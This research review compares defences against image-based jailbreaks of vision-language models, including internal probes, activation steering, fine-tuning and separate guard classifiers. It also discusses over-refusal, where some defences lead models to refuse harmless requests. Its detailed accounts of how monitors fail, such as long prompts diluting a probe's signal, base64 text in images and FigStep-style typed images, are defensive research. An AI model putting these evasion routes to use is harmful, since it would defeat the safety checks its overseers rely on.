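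None of the five studies tests its detector on harmless images in FigStep's format. FigStep pairs its pictures with a standard typed request to fill in the empty numbered list shown in the image, and a detector could learn to recognise that wording. In tests by Azov and colleagues, a detector that ignored images flagged every FigStep attack, though it also flagged 53% of the harmless visual inputs. Jiang and colleagues included harmless questions in FigStep's step-by-step format in their text test, and HiddenDetect did well on it. The image version would pair the same typed request with a picture headed "Steps to bake bread". If a monitor let that through and flagged "Steps to build a bomb", that would be much better evidence that it detects harm.

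### Why the useful layers come after the projector

Suppose one user uploads a photo of a medicine bottle and asks how to slip its contents into someone's drink, while another uploads the same photo and asks how to recycle the bottle. LLaVA's projector receives only the image, so its output is the same in both cases, and a classifier that reads only this output will give both requests the same score.

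After the language model's attention layers start to combine picture and question, it takes more layers before a simple classifier can use the result. Hua and colleagues say they prefer the middle layers because early layers hold low-level features, while the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, the model's training task. In HiddenDetect, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts grew through the middle layers and shrank toward the end. On FigStep images, Jiang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 when they read only the selected layers of LLaVA, 0.64 when they read all layers, and 0.50, the level of guessing, when they read only the layers they had left out.

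The middle layers are only a starting point for the search, though, because the best layers vary with the model and the type of input. For text, full calibration of SALLIE selected the first half of the network in both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. For images, it selected the second half of Gemma-3, layers 8 to 15 of 32 in Phi-3.5, and the last quarter of SmolVLM2. Gan and colleagues found that reading only the first few layers worked badly in LLaVA, while reading only those around layer 20, where HiddenDetect's signal is strong, worked badly in Janus-Pro. Reading layers spread across the whole depth was more reliable in both models.

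The token position matters too. Hua and colleagues found that the last token gave a clearer signal than an average over all tokens, which OmniGuard uses. Azov and colleagues mostly agree, and averaging flagged more than 80% of harmless text in their tests. But for images on Gemma-3, averaging caught 76% of the rendered prompt injections that the last token had missed entirely. Some attacks may produce a signal at the image tokens that doesn't reach the end of the input.

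These results count against guarding the projector of a LLaVA-type model. A proposal to guard "the fusion layer" may mean the projector, but Jiang and colleagues use "fusion layers" for the middle of the language model, where a monitor can respond to the picture and question together. A monitor at the projector could still help when all the harm is in the picture, as with a tampered image or a page of written instructions, but how well it would work is unclear because the main layer comparisons in these studies were all made inside the language model. The advice would change for a cross-attention model such as Flamingo. There, the text's hidden states already contain image information after the first added layer, so a monitor at one of the fusion layers could in principle detect a request split between image and text.

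## What happens when a defence changes the hidden states?

A monitor can flag a request to slip medicine into someone's drink, but the developer still has to decide what the system does next. Steering changes the hidden state so that the model refuses. Ideally, a user who asks how to recycle the medicine bottle gets the same answer as they would without steering, but poor steering can make answers to harmless questions worse. The least selective methods steer on every input that contains an image, while more selective ones are designed to leave harmless inputs alone.

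### CMRM and the effect of a blank image

Liu and colleagues developed CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation) after finding that even a blank image makes LLaVA less safe. They treat the hidden state of an input with an image as an ideal state plus an unwanted shift, which they estimate with a meaningless image:

$$h(x, I) = h^*(x, I) + \alpha\,[h(x, I_0) - h(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the text, $I$ is the user's image and $I_0$ is a blank one. The ideal state $h^*$ would contain what the picture shows without the side effect of having a picture at all. Solving for it gives the correction:

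$$h^*(x, I) = h(x, I) + \alpha\,[h(x) - h(x, I_0)]$$

CMRM applies this to the last token's hidden state in every layer. The sample-level version computes the difference in brackets for each input, so it has to run the model on the text alone and again on the text with a blank image. The dataset-level version computes these differences in advance for a set of examples and uses their first principal component for every input.

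Both the preprint and the published paper contain a sign error. They define $v = h(x) - h(x, I_0)$ and subtract it from the hidden state, although their derivation adds it. An example with invented numbers shows why adding is correct. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first for how close the model is to complying with a harmful request and the second for what the picture shows. A harmful request on its own is at (1, 1). A blank image moves it to (3, 2), and a harmful photo moves it to (4, 5). Then $v$ is (1, 1) − (3, 2) = (−2, −1). Adding $v$ to (4, 5) gives (2, 4), which is closer to the text-only state (1, 1), while subtracting it gives (6, 6), which is farther away.

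A plot in Liu and colleagues' preprint shows CMRM moving the hidden states of image inputs toward those of text inputs, so the experiments presumably used the right sign. A developer who implements the formula as printed would move them further from those of text inputs. The sign also needs checking in the dataset-level version, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

On VLSafe, sample-level CMRM cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the dataset-level version cut it to 5.4%. General performance fell only slightly in these tests. With the sample-level version, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%, and a GPT-4 score for open-ended answers about photographs fell from 79.2 to 77.3.

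The results depended on which layers CMRM corrected and how strongly. In one test on LLaVA, 4.3% of answers were still unsafe when CMRM corrected all 32 layers, compared with 16.9% when it corrected only layers 5 to 24. A strength of $\alpha = 1$ worked best overall. At $\alpha = 2$, the hidden states moved well outside their usual range and the answers got worse.

CMRM also seems to do more than undo the shift. When the user's image is blank, a correction of strength 1 should return the hidden state to its text-only value, making the model about as safe as it is on text. On the online jailbreak prompts that Liu and colleagues took from an existing dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of text-only inputs, but to 4.2% of inputs with a blank image and CMRM. This may be because the corrections accumulate. Each layer receives a full correction even though the previous layer's correction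 has already moved its input.

### When another team tested CMRM

Wei and colleagues ran the sample-level version on the same 7B model and got much worse results. Their comparison also includes AdaShield, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, and ECSO, which replaces the image with a caption. Neither needs access to hidden states. ShiftDC and JRS-Rem are steering methods. The first three columns give the attack success rate for harmful text with a matching picture and lettering, where lower is better. RedTeam2K is a set of 2,000 harmful requests. The last three columns are scores on ordinary tasks, where higher is better.

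| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 49.8% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 35.3% | 22.2% | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1,292.3 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1,505.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1,573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |

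The fall on MME is even worse than it looks, because it left the models scoring about as well as if they had ignored the images. MME asks two questions about each image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Each of its 14 subtasks awards up to 100 points for the share of correct answers and up to 100 for the share of images with both answers correct. A model that said yes to everything would earn 50 points per subtask, or 700 in total. With CMRM, LLaVA scored 680, ShareGPT4V 702 and InternVL 640.

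A model that gives garbled responses can appear safer than it is. Wei and colleagues checked each response with a search for refusal phrases and two safety classifiers, and counted it as a jailbreak only if at least two of the three flagged it as harmful. If a response is too garbled to be harmful, both classifiers will probably rate it as safe, and it will count as a refusal. Some of CMRM's apparent protection on MM-SafetyBench may therefore come from garbled responses.

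The choice of test inputs probably explains part of the disagreement about safety. The pictures in VLSafe are harmless, and a blank image may be a good substitute for them. The pictures in HADES match the harmful request and shift the hidden state further than a blank image does, so subtracting the effect of a blank image removes only part of the shift.

Both teams measured utility on ScienceQA, so the test inputs can't explain why their results disagree. Liu and colleagues found a loss of 2 points with the sample-level version, while Wei and colleagues found a loss of 19. The teams probably implemented the method differently. Wei and colleagues write that CMRM "subtracts" a vector obtained by comparing the text-only state with the blank-image state, which leaves the vector's sign unclear. If they followed the printed formula, they pushed the states in the wrong direction. They have published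 their code, so someone could check. They may also have handled accumulation across layers differently, and they were testing CMRM as a competitor to their own method.

These results show that a developer can implement CMRM from the paper in good faith and end up with a VLM that hardly uses its images. The small losses Liu and colleagues report are therefore not a reliable guide to how much performance another implementation will lose. The results don't establish that a correct implementation would damage a model this badly.

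### Removing part of the shift

An image shifts the hidden state partly because it contains information, so a defence that cancelled the whole shift would also discard that information. One solution is to find a direction associated with safety and correct the hidden state only along that direction. *VLM-GUARD* takes this approach, as does ShiftDC, which Zou and colleagues proposed alongside their account of perception failure.

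ShiftDC averages the hidden states of harmful text prompts and of harmless ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as its safety direction. It then measures how the input's hidden states shift when the model is given the image instead of a caption. It removes the part of this shift that lies along the safety direction and keeps the rest. If perception failure causes the jailbreaks, this should let the model recognise the danger again.

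In the table, ShiftDC barely lowers attack success on HADES, though it reduces utility much less than CMRM does. It worked better on the ShareGPT4V model, lowering attack success on HADES from 71.7% to 26.5%. Wei and colleagues built ShiftDC's safety direction from MM-SafetyBench prompts, which may have given it an advantage on that benchmark. ShiftDC also has to generate a caption before the model can answer.

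JRS-Rem, Wei and colleagues' own method, corrects along a different direction, the $d$ that leads from the average refusal to the average jailbreak. It runs the model with and without the image, takes the shift $\Delta h$ at each layer and calculates how closely it points along $d$:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\Delta h \cdot d}{\|\Delta h\|}$$

If $\tilde{s}$ is above 0.2, JRS-Rem subtracts the part of the shift along $d$ from the last token's hidden state:

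$$\hat{h} = h - (\Delta h \cdot d)\,d$$

Otherwise it changes nothing. It makes the correction only once, before the model picks the first word of its answer.

In the example with two numbers, let $d$ be (1, 0). The harmful request's state is (1, 1) without the photo and (4, 5) with it, so the shift is (3, 4). The shift's length is 5 and its component along $d$ is 3, so $\tilde{s}$ is 0.6. That is above the threshold, so JRS-Rem subtracts (3, 0) and the state becomes (1, 5). The second number, which represents the picture's content, is still 5.

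Another example is a harmless question at (0, 1) with a photo that shifts it by (0.5, 5). Here $\tilde{s}$ is about 0.1, so JRS-Rem leaves the state at (0.5, 6). The table compares this with dataset-level CMRM, which uses the same vector (−2, −1) for both inputs.

| Defence | Harmful request with photo | Harmless question with photo |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 5) | (0.5, 6) |
| CMRM, fixed vector | (2, 4) | (−1.5, 5) |
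| JRS-Rem | (1, 5) | (0.5, 6) |

CMRM corrects the harmful request too little, because the photo shifted the request's hidden states further than a blank image would. It also changes the hidden states of the harmless question, which needed no correction.

Wei and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing that jailbreaks usually scored above 0.3 and harmless inputs below 0.1. Without a threshold, attack success on HADES was 11.4%, only one point lower than with it, but LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 64.0% to 59.3%. The fall was nearly 10 points on questions with images, since more than half of the questions have none and JRS-Rem can't affect those. With a threshold of 0.2, accuracy didn't fall. The results on HADES and ScienceQA slightly overstate how well the defence works, because Wei and colleagues used both sets to choose the threshold, but the same threshold also worked on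 five other VLMs.

JRS-Rem was weakest on LLaVA when the text was innocuous and the harmful content was in the image. On this version of HADES, attack success fell only from 67.0% to 35.3%, almost exactly what AdaShield achieved by adding instructions to the prompt. LLaVA may often fail to detect the harm in such inputs, in which case removing an obstacle to refusal wouldn't be enough. The same inputs succeeded only 9.2% of the time on ShareGPT4V and 3.6% on InternVL, so the problem may be specific to LLaVA.

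### NullSteer and a protected subspace

The simplest way to make a model refuse is to add the same refusal vector to every hidden state. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, show that this also moves the hidden states of harmless inputs, which explains why the model starts refusing them. Their method, NullSteer, makes the change depend on the hidden state:

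$$h' = h + \lambda\, M P h$$

The matrix $P$ removes everything in $h$ that resembles a set of harmless examples. The matrix $M$ turns what remains into a push toward refusal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that push.

To build $P$, Zhu and colleagues collect the hidden states of harmless inputs as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. They then look for the directions at right angles to all of those columns, which together form the null space of $H_b$. If the columns of $\hat{U}$ are vectors of length 1 that span this space at right angles to each other, then

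$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top \quad \text{and} \quad P H_b = 0$$

For every harmless example in the set, $Ph$ is zero, so the push is zero whatever $M$ contains. The protection is approximate in practice because the method also treats as null any direction in which the harmless examples vary only slightly.

In the two-number example, suppose all the harmless examples lie along the vertical axis, at points such as (0, 4) and (0, 6). Then $P$ keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. Let $M$ multiply by −0.75 and let $\lambda$ be 1. For the harmful state (4, 5), $P$ gives (4, 0), $M$ turns that into (−3, 0), and adding this to the original state gives (1, 5). A harmless state at (0, 6) doesn't move, but a new harmless state slightly off the axis, at (0.5, 6), moves to (0.125, 6).

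The guarantee therefore covers only inputs that resemble the harmless examples closely enough. Zhu and colleagues report that utility stopped improving at about eight harmless activations. Eight vectors can span at most eight dimensions, while a hidden state in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA has 5,120. The guarantee covers a tiny part of that space, and an unfamiliar harmless input that falls outside it may still be steered. A larger set would protect more but leave fewer directions for steering harmful inputs. The good utility scores are evidence that the method works on those tests, but they don't follow from the guarantee.

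Zhu and colleagues calculate $M$ directly from the hidden states of harmful prompts, with one term that pulls them toward refusal and another that keeps the change small. They say a third term suppresses the effect of harmful image content, but as printed it pulls the change toward that effect, so a developer should check the sign here too. Removing the third term made little difference in their tests. On MiniGPT-4, the toxicity score rose from 2.9% to 3.6%.

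The main comparison is with ASTRA, which Wang, Wang and Zhang introduced in *Steering Away from Harm* (2025). ASTRA masks parts of an attack image to find which ones contribute to the harmful response, then builds a steering vector from those parts. The table shows results on 110 harmful prompts, with image perturbations of unlimited size.

| Model | Attack success: none / ASTRA / NullSteer | MM-Vet: none / ASTRA / NullSteer |
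|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 53.64% / 9.09% / 7.32% | 19.40 / 20.62 / 21.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.64% / 12.43% / 10.25% | 32.62 / 30.55 / 31.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.36% / 15.45% / 13.25% | 49.13 / 48.66 / 49.02 |

Both methods stop most of the attacks and lower MM-Vet scores only slightly. NullSteer does better by about two points in safety and less than one in utility. Differences of that size, measured on 110 prompts and the 218 questions in MM-Vet, are weak evidence that the null space helps.

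Zhu and colleagues also used XSTest to test harmless requests that sound dangerous, and scores stayed the same or rose slightly with both methods. This is useful evidence because they set out to solve over-refusal, which an ordinary skills test can miss. The safety results are closer to a best case, because the team built the steering vectors for each perturbation strength from images altered by the same attack at that strength.

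### SafeSteer and adjustable strength

JRS-Rem subtracts the amount that the image added along $d$, and NullSteer steers more strongly when more of the hidden state lies outside the harmless subspace. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a classifier to set the steering strength.

One defence starts by comparing the hidden states for two versions of the same input, one with a safety prefix such as "As an AI assistant, …" and one without. The difference is a rough steering vector for that input. It contains the effect of the safety context, but also incidental effects of adding more words.

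To separate these, Zeng and colleagues collect rough vectors from many harmful and harmless inputs and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of what the vectors have in common. Five directions worked best on LLaVA. If $B$ holds these directions as columns, the method splits each new rough vector $v$ into a part inside this "safety subspace" and a remainder, then enlarges the first and shrinks the second:

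$$v_{\text{final}} = \gamma_{\text{amp}}\, BB^\top v + \gamma_{\text{sup}}\,(v - BB^\top v)$$

Suppose the subspace is the horizontal axis, the enlarging factor is 1.5 and the shrinking factor is 0.5. A rough vector of (−2, 1) would become (−3, 0.5), which points more directly toward refusal.

The classifier reads the last token's hidden states in the final layers and estimates the probability $p$ that the input is malicious. The steering strength is

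$$\alpha = \alpha_{\text{init}}(2p - 1)$$

With $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ at 1, the strength is 0.8 for an input with $p = 0.9$ and zero for one with $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.1$ the strength is −0.8, so SafeSteer pushes the model away from the safety direction to make answers to harmless questions more informative. But if the classifier mistakes a jailbreak for a harmless request, SafeSteer pushes the model toward compliance, which could leave the model less safe than with no defence.

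The changes are also large. SafeSteer scales each added vector to match the length of the hidden state, so at full strength the two are equally long. It adds these vectors in one middle layer while the model generates roughly the first 30 tokens.

Zeng and colleagues tested 40 requests about illegal activity in eight forms, including FigStep, HADES and several kinds of perturbation. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, average attack success fell from 62.8% to 5.9%, while the MM-Vet score rose from 28.1 to 29.8. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attack success fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the MM-Vet score barely changed, from 52.6 to 52.5.

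They then added the components one at a time on LLaVA, which shows where the protection comes from.

| Components | Attack success | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Prefix only when the classifier flags the input | 21.2% | 27.8 |
| Adding the rough steering vector | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| Cleaning the vector in the subspace | 10.9% | 29.7 |
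| Adjusting the strength (full SafeSteer) | 5.9% | 29.8 |

The prefix, which doesn't change any hidden states directly, accounts for 42 of the 57 points by which SafeSteer reduces attack success. The classifier then restores nearly all the utility lost to the prefix. A developer could therefore get most of SafeSteer's benefit from a monitor that adds a sentence when it raises an alarm. Steering accounts for the other 15 points, which is still worthwhile, but cleaning the vector contributes only 2.5 of them.

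The utility scores depend on the classifier recognising harmless inputs, but Zeng and colleagues tested it only on harmless inputs from MM-Vet. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.99, but a classifier can reach that level by learning to recognise MM-Vet inputs. If it gave a nurse's question about an overdose a high score, SafeSteer would add the prefix and push the model toward refusal at nearly full strength.

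ASTRA did worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' tests. It cut the attack success rate on LLaVA to 9.7%, but lowered the model's MM-Vet score by 2.8 points. On MiniGPT-4, 22.5% of attacks still succeeded, and the MM-Vet score fell from 23.3 to 19.7, whereas Zhu and colleagues had measured a small rise. The two teams used different versions of MiniGPT-4, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Most of the attacks that succeeded on the smaller version were FigStep or UMK attacks. ASTRA builds its vectors from perturbed images, so it isn't surprising that it was less effective against requests written as text in an image.

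SafeSteer adds little delay. On MM-Vet, it raised LLaVA's average response time from 1.71 to 2.05 seconds. For harmful requests, response time fell from 4.26 to 2.42 seconds, presumably because a refusal is shorter than a set of instructions.

### Training the model instead

A developer who can retrain the model could use safety fine-tuning instead of steering. Liu and colleagues included VLGuard in their comparison, which trains a VLM on examples of safe answers to image-and-text requests. The mixed version adds these examples to the model's original training data. The post-hoc version trains the finished model on them, with a small amount of ordinary data to discourage unnecessary refusals. The table shows unsafe answers on VLSafe and on the jailbreak prompts collected online, followed by two utility scores.

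| Model and defence | VLSafe | Online jailbreaks | Open-ended answers | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 61.53% | 21.52% | 79.2 | 68.03 |
| CMRM, dataset-level | 5.41% | 8.33% | 78.7 | 65.89 |
| CMRM, sample-level | 3.15% | 4.55% | 77.3 | 66.14 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 2.03% | 0.76% | 87.8 | 69.28 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23% | 2.27% | 88.1 | 67.32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 31.80% | 12.42% | 89.7 | 73.10 |
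| CMRM, dataset-level | 4.95% | 4.92% | 90.5 | 73.20 |
| CMRM, sample-level | 0.79% | 3.03% | 89.6 | 72.65 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 1.13% | 0.38% | 90.4 | 72.84 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.56% | 0.00% | 87.5 | 72.15 |

On the 7B model, both versions of VLGuard beat both versions of CMRM in every column of the results table, and also when Liu and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank or noisy ones. Fine-tuning with VLGuard raised the score for open-ended answers by almost 9 points, while CMRM lowered it slightly.

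The 13B results are closer. Dataset-level CMRM had the best utility scores, by very small margins, but left about 5% of answers unsafe. Sample-level CMRM beat mixed VLGuard on VLSafe by 0.34 percentage points, or about three answers out of 888, since a fifth of the questions had been set aside to estimate CMRM's vectors. With noisy pictures, it also beat post-hoc VLGuard by about one answer. These are the sample-level version's only two wins across both models, although Liu and colleagues write that CMRM did better "under several scenarios".

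The paper describes the comparison with VLGuard as unfair because VLGuard uses a specially prepared dataset and extra computation. That is a reasonable methodological point, but it shouldn't matter to a developer who has the resources for both options. In the paper's tests, fine-tuning protected better, usually with equal or better utility, and it doesn't require extra passes through the model for every request.

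The comparison covers only CMRM, the least selective of these methods. JRS-Rem did far better than CMRM in Wei and colleagues' tests, so steering may perform closer to fine-tuning than this table suggests. The utility tests also leave out borderline requests, so we can't tell whether VLGuard's low unsafe rates came partly from refusing too much, as models trained to refuse can do.

### Where steering is still useful

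Steering makes most sense for someone who can change an open model's hidden states but can't retrain it. A university department, for example, might host a VLM on its own server but lack the data, hardware or expertise for safety fine-tuning. JRS-Rem needs 50 examples of jailbreaks and 50 of refusals to estimate its direction. When Wei and colleagues repeated the estimate on LLaVA with different random samples, they got very similar directions. The department could also turn the correction off without keeping a second copy of the weights.

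Steering could also serve as a temporary fix. A company that discovers a new image attack may be able to estimate and test a steering direction before it can prepare data and retrain the model. A direction that works against the attack still has to pass tests on ordinary requests, and the conflicting results on CMRM suggest that the company should run those tests on its own implementation.

A third use is as an extra layer on a model that already has good safety training. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, JRS-Rem cut attack success from 11.1% to 2.0% on HADES and from 17.4% to 4.3% on MM-SafetyBench, while the model's MM-Vet score fell from 57.6 to 56.4. Attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B was already lower, and the gain was smaller. It fell from 2.4% to 0.9% on HADES and from 6.0% to 2.9% on MM-SafetyBench, while ScienceQA accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.3%. If harmful requests are rare, a loss of 1.5 points on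 ordinary questions could affect many more users than the jailbreaks the defence prevents.

JRS-Rem also can't help when an image makes a model refuse too much. It acts only when an image moves the hidden state toward compliance, so every correction pushes the state toward refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B already refuses more borderline requests when they come with a blank image. A developer who wanted to use JRS-Rem on that model would have to check whether those refusals increase, which MM-Vet, ScienceQA and MME aren't designed to measure.

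## Is an internal monitor better than a separate safety classifier?

Most of SafeSteer's benefit came from a classifier that used the VLM's hidden states to determine when to add a safety sentence to the prompt. A developer could instead use a guard model, a separate network trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The guard model doesn't need access to hidden states, but it has to process every input separately from the VLM.

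### The cost of checking each request

A model must compute its hidden states to answer at all, so a probe adds only the work of turning them into a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the difference using Gemma 3, a family of open models. They assume 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers for the 27-billion-parameter version. A linear probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, so the operations per token come to

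$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

OmniGuard's speed-up of about 120 times comes from a timing test on text. Verma and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, in English, Spanish, French, Telugu and base64. On one graphics card, OmniGuard averaged 0.04 seconds per language, seemingly for the whole set. The next fastest method, the 1-billion-parameter guard model DuoGuard, took 4.85 seconds, and Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, took 87 seconds.

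The 0.04 seconds excludes the time the 70-billion-parameter model takes to produce the hidden states. This is fair if that model is about to answer the request anyway. But a company that wants to check old documents, or answers from another model, has to run the large model just to get the hidden states, and a small guard model could easily need less compute. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) includes one full run of the model in the compute its probe needs to score a new case.

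The test included no images, but the same reasoning applies to them. A separate guard model has to repeat the work of encoding the image and processing its tokens, while a probe inside the VLM can use the vectors the VLM has already computed.

### Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The savings from using probes would matter little if they were much less accurate than separate classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) compared probes with prompted language models on a task from Google's own products. The monitor had to decide whether a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because harmful requests resemble ordinary security work. For example, a student might ask how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach, or a programmer might ask Gemini to check some code for weaknesses.

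The team trained its probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and read one layer halfway through the model. The tests included kinds of prompt absent from training, such as conversations that turned malicious over several messages and prompts that approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In these long prompts, a harmful request came before, after or between large collections of code.

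A probe gives each token a score, and the designs differ mainly in how they combine these into one score for the prompt. The simplest takes the average:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $w$ is a set of learned weights and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, of which 50 belong to a harmful request and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. This mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of the attacks in long contexts.

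An attention probe learns which tokens should count for more, but it still missed 87.88% of the long-context attacks. MultiMax uses only the highest-scoring token, so the length of the prompt no longer dilutes the signal. However, with a million harmless tokens, it is more likely that one will score high by accident. When applied to a trained attention probe, this rule caught every long-context attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

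The design they selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then keeps the highest average:

$$f(S) = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. In the example, a window inside the harmful request scores 5 however much code surrounds it. A single odd token usually has less effect, because its neighbours count too. This probe missed 3.03% of long-context attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did about as well overall, but its training cost 22 times as much.

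The team combined the error rates from nine test sets into one weighted error. The table shows five of them.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |
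| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |

The weighted error counts some kinds of mistake more heavily than others, so it is not the share of prompts that a classifier gets wrong. According to the paper, false alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts then counts as much as ten of missed attacks. However, the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weight of 5, the same error rates give about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash, which puts the probe further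 behind than it is in the headline figures.

Even so, the probe beat Flash-Lite and came fairly close to the two larger models, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. It did better than Flash on long-context attacks and worse on multi-turn ones. The error bars are wide, partly because a probe's accuracy depends on its random starting values. The team trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

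Kramár and colleagues say that the findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. All the tests used text. The main ones concerned cyber misuse, and an appendix reports results for the probe designs on other datasets, such as ethics questions and news articles. The study shows that a company can run probes in production, but not that they catch attacks carried by images. The dilution problem may still apply to VLMs, because a picture can add hundreds of tokens to a short question. OmniGuard averages hidden states over all tokens, so it would be worth testing whether larger images make a harmful question harder for it to detect.

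### A hundred harmful requests in a million

Even a monitor with far fewer false positives than CIDER can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful requests and has a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
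|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | about 590 | 15% |

At a 1% false positive rate, a person reviewing the alarms would read about 112 requests to find one that was harmful. The calculation is the same for a probe and a guard model, so both need very low false positive rates if an alarm leads directly to a refusal.

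Detectors for images have not reached this level. *VLMShield* (2026) describes a detector for image-and-text prompts that, at one setting, stopped every attack in one test and accepted 96.33% of harmless prompts. On the imaginary service, it would flag about 36,700 harmless requests along with the 100 harmful ones. The contrastive detectors that read hidden states in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL flagged between 10% and 25% of harmless inputs, which would mean at least 100,000 false alarms.

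A developer may accept more false alarms when a missed attack could do great harm. Anthropic did this with the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model. It set a wider "safety margin" than on earlier models, which blocks more legitimate security work but gives greater confidence that the classifiers will catch attacks.

### What a separate classifier does better

A guard model reads the input itself, so one guard can protect several models, including those whose hidden states the developer can't access. It also keeps working when the developer replaces the main model. But a probe's weights fit only the hidden states it was trained on. Cunningham and colleagues did their main analysis with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while their production system protects Sonnet 4.5 and uses a probe on that model's hidden states.

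Retraining a probe takes little data, which weakens the objection. Sadhu and colleagues fit theirs from ten labelled pairs of examples for each source of data. Resetting the threshold takes more care. In their tests on text, the probe's direction carried over partly to new subject areas, but keeping one threshold across subjects raised the false positive rate to between 77% and 94%. Changing the model may not make the threshold this unreliable, but a developer would have to repeat the tests to find out.

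A guard model also need not have the same blind spots as the model it protects. OmniGuard missed nearly all the harmful requests written in base64 inside a picture, probably because the underlying model couldn't read them. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate guard, caught 98.8% of the same pictures. The test contained no harmless pictures of base64, so the guard may have flagged the strange text rather than the harmful requests. Still, a system with both would have caught attacks that OmniGuard alone missed.

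Some of these blind spots do little harm. If a VLM can't read base64, it probably can't carry out instructions written in it. In text experiments by Verma and colleagues, OmniGuard tended to detect harm better in languages where the underlying model was also better at judging sentiment. An input is dangerous when the model understands it well enough to answer but the probe classifies its hidden states as safe. Zou and colleagues' text-trained probes missed most unsafe image requests, which suggests that this can happen with images.

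Separate guards also have serious weaknesses on images. On six sets of pictures paired with questions, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 47% of attacks on average and OmniGuard caught 95%, although neither figure accounts for false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares several separate guards on HarmImg, a test set of image-only inputs, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. A guard that reasons before giving a verdict scored 71, a faster one that outputs only a label scored 66, and another guard built to handle images scored 0.48.

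On text, probes have sometimes beaten separate safety classifiers. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did better than Llama Guard 3 and several general language models on the WildGuard test set. These results make it hard to argue that a separate classifier is more accurate simply because it is larger.

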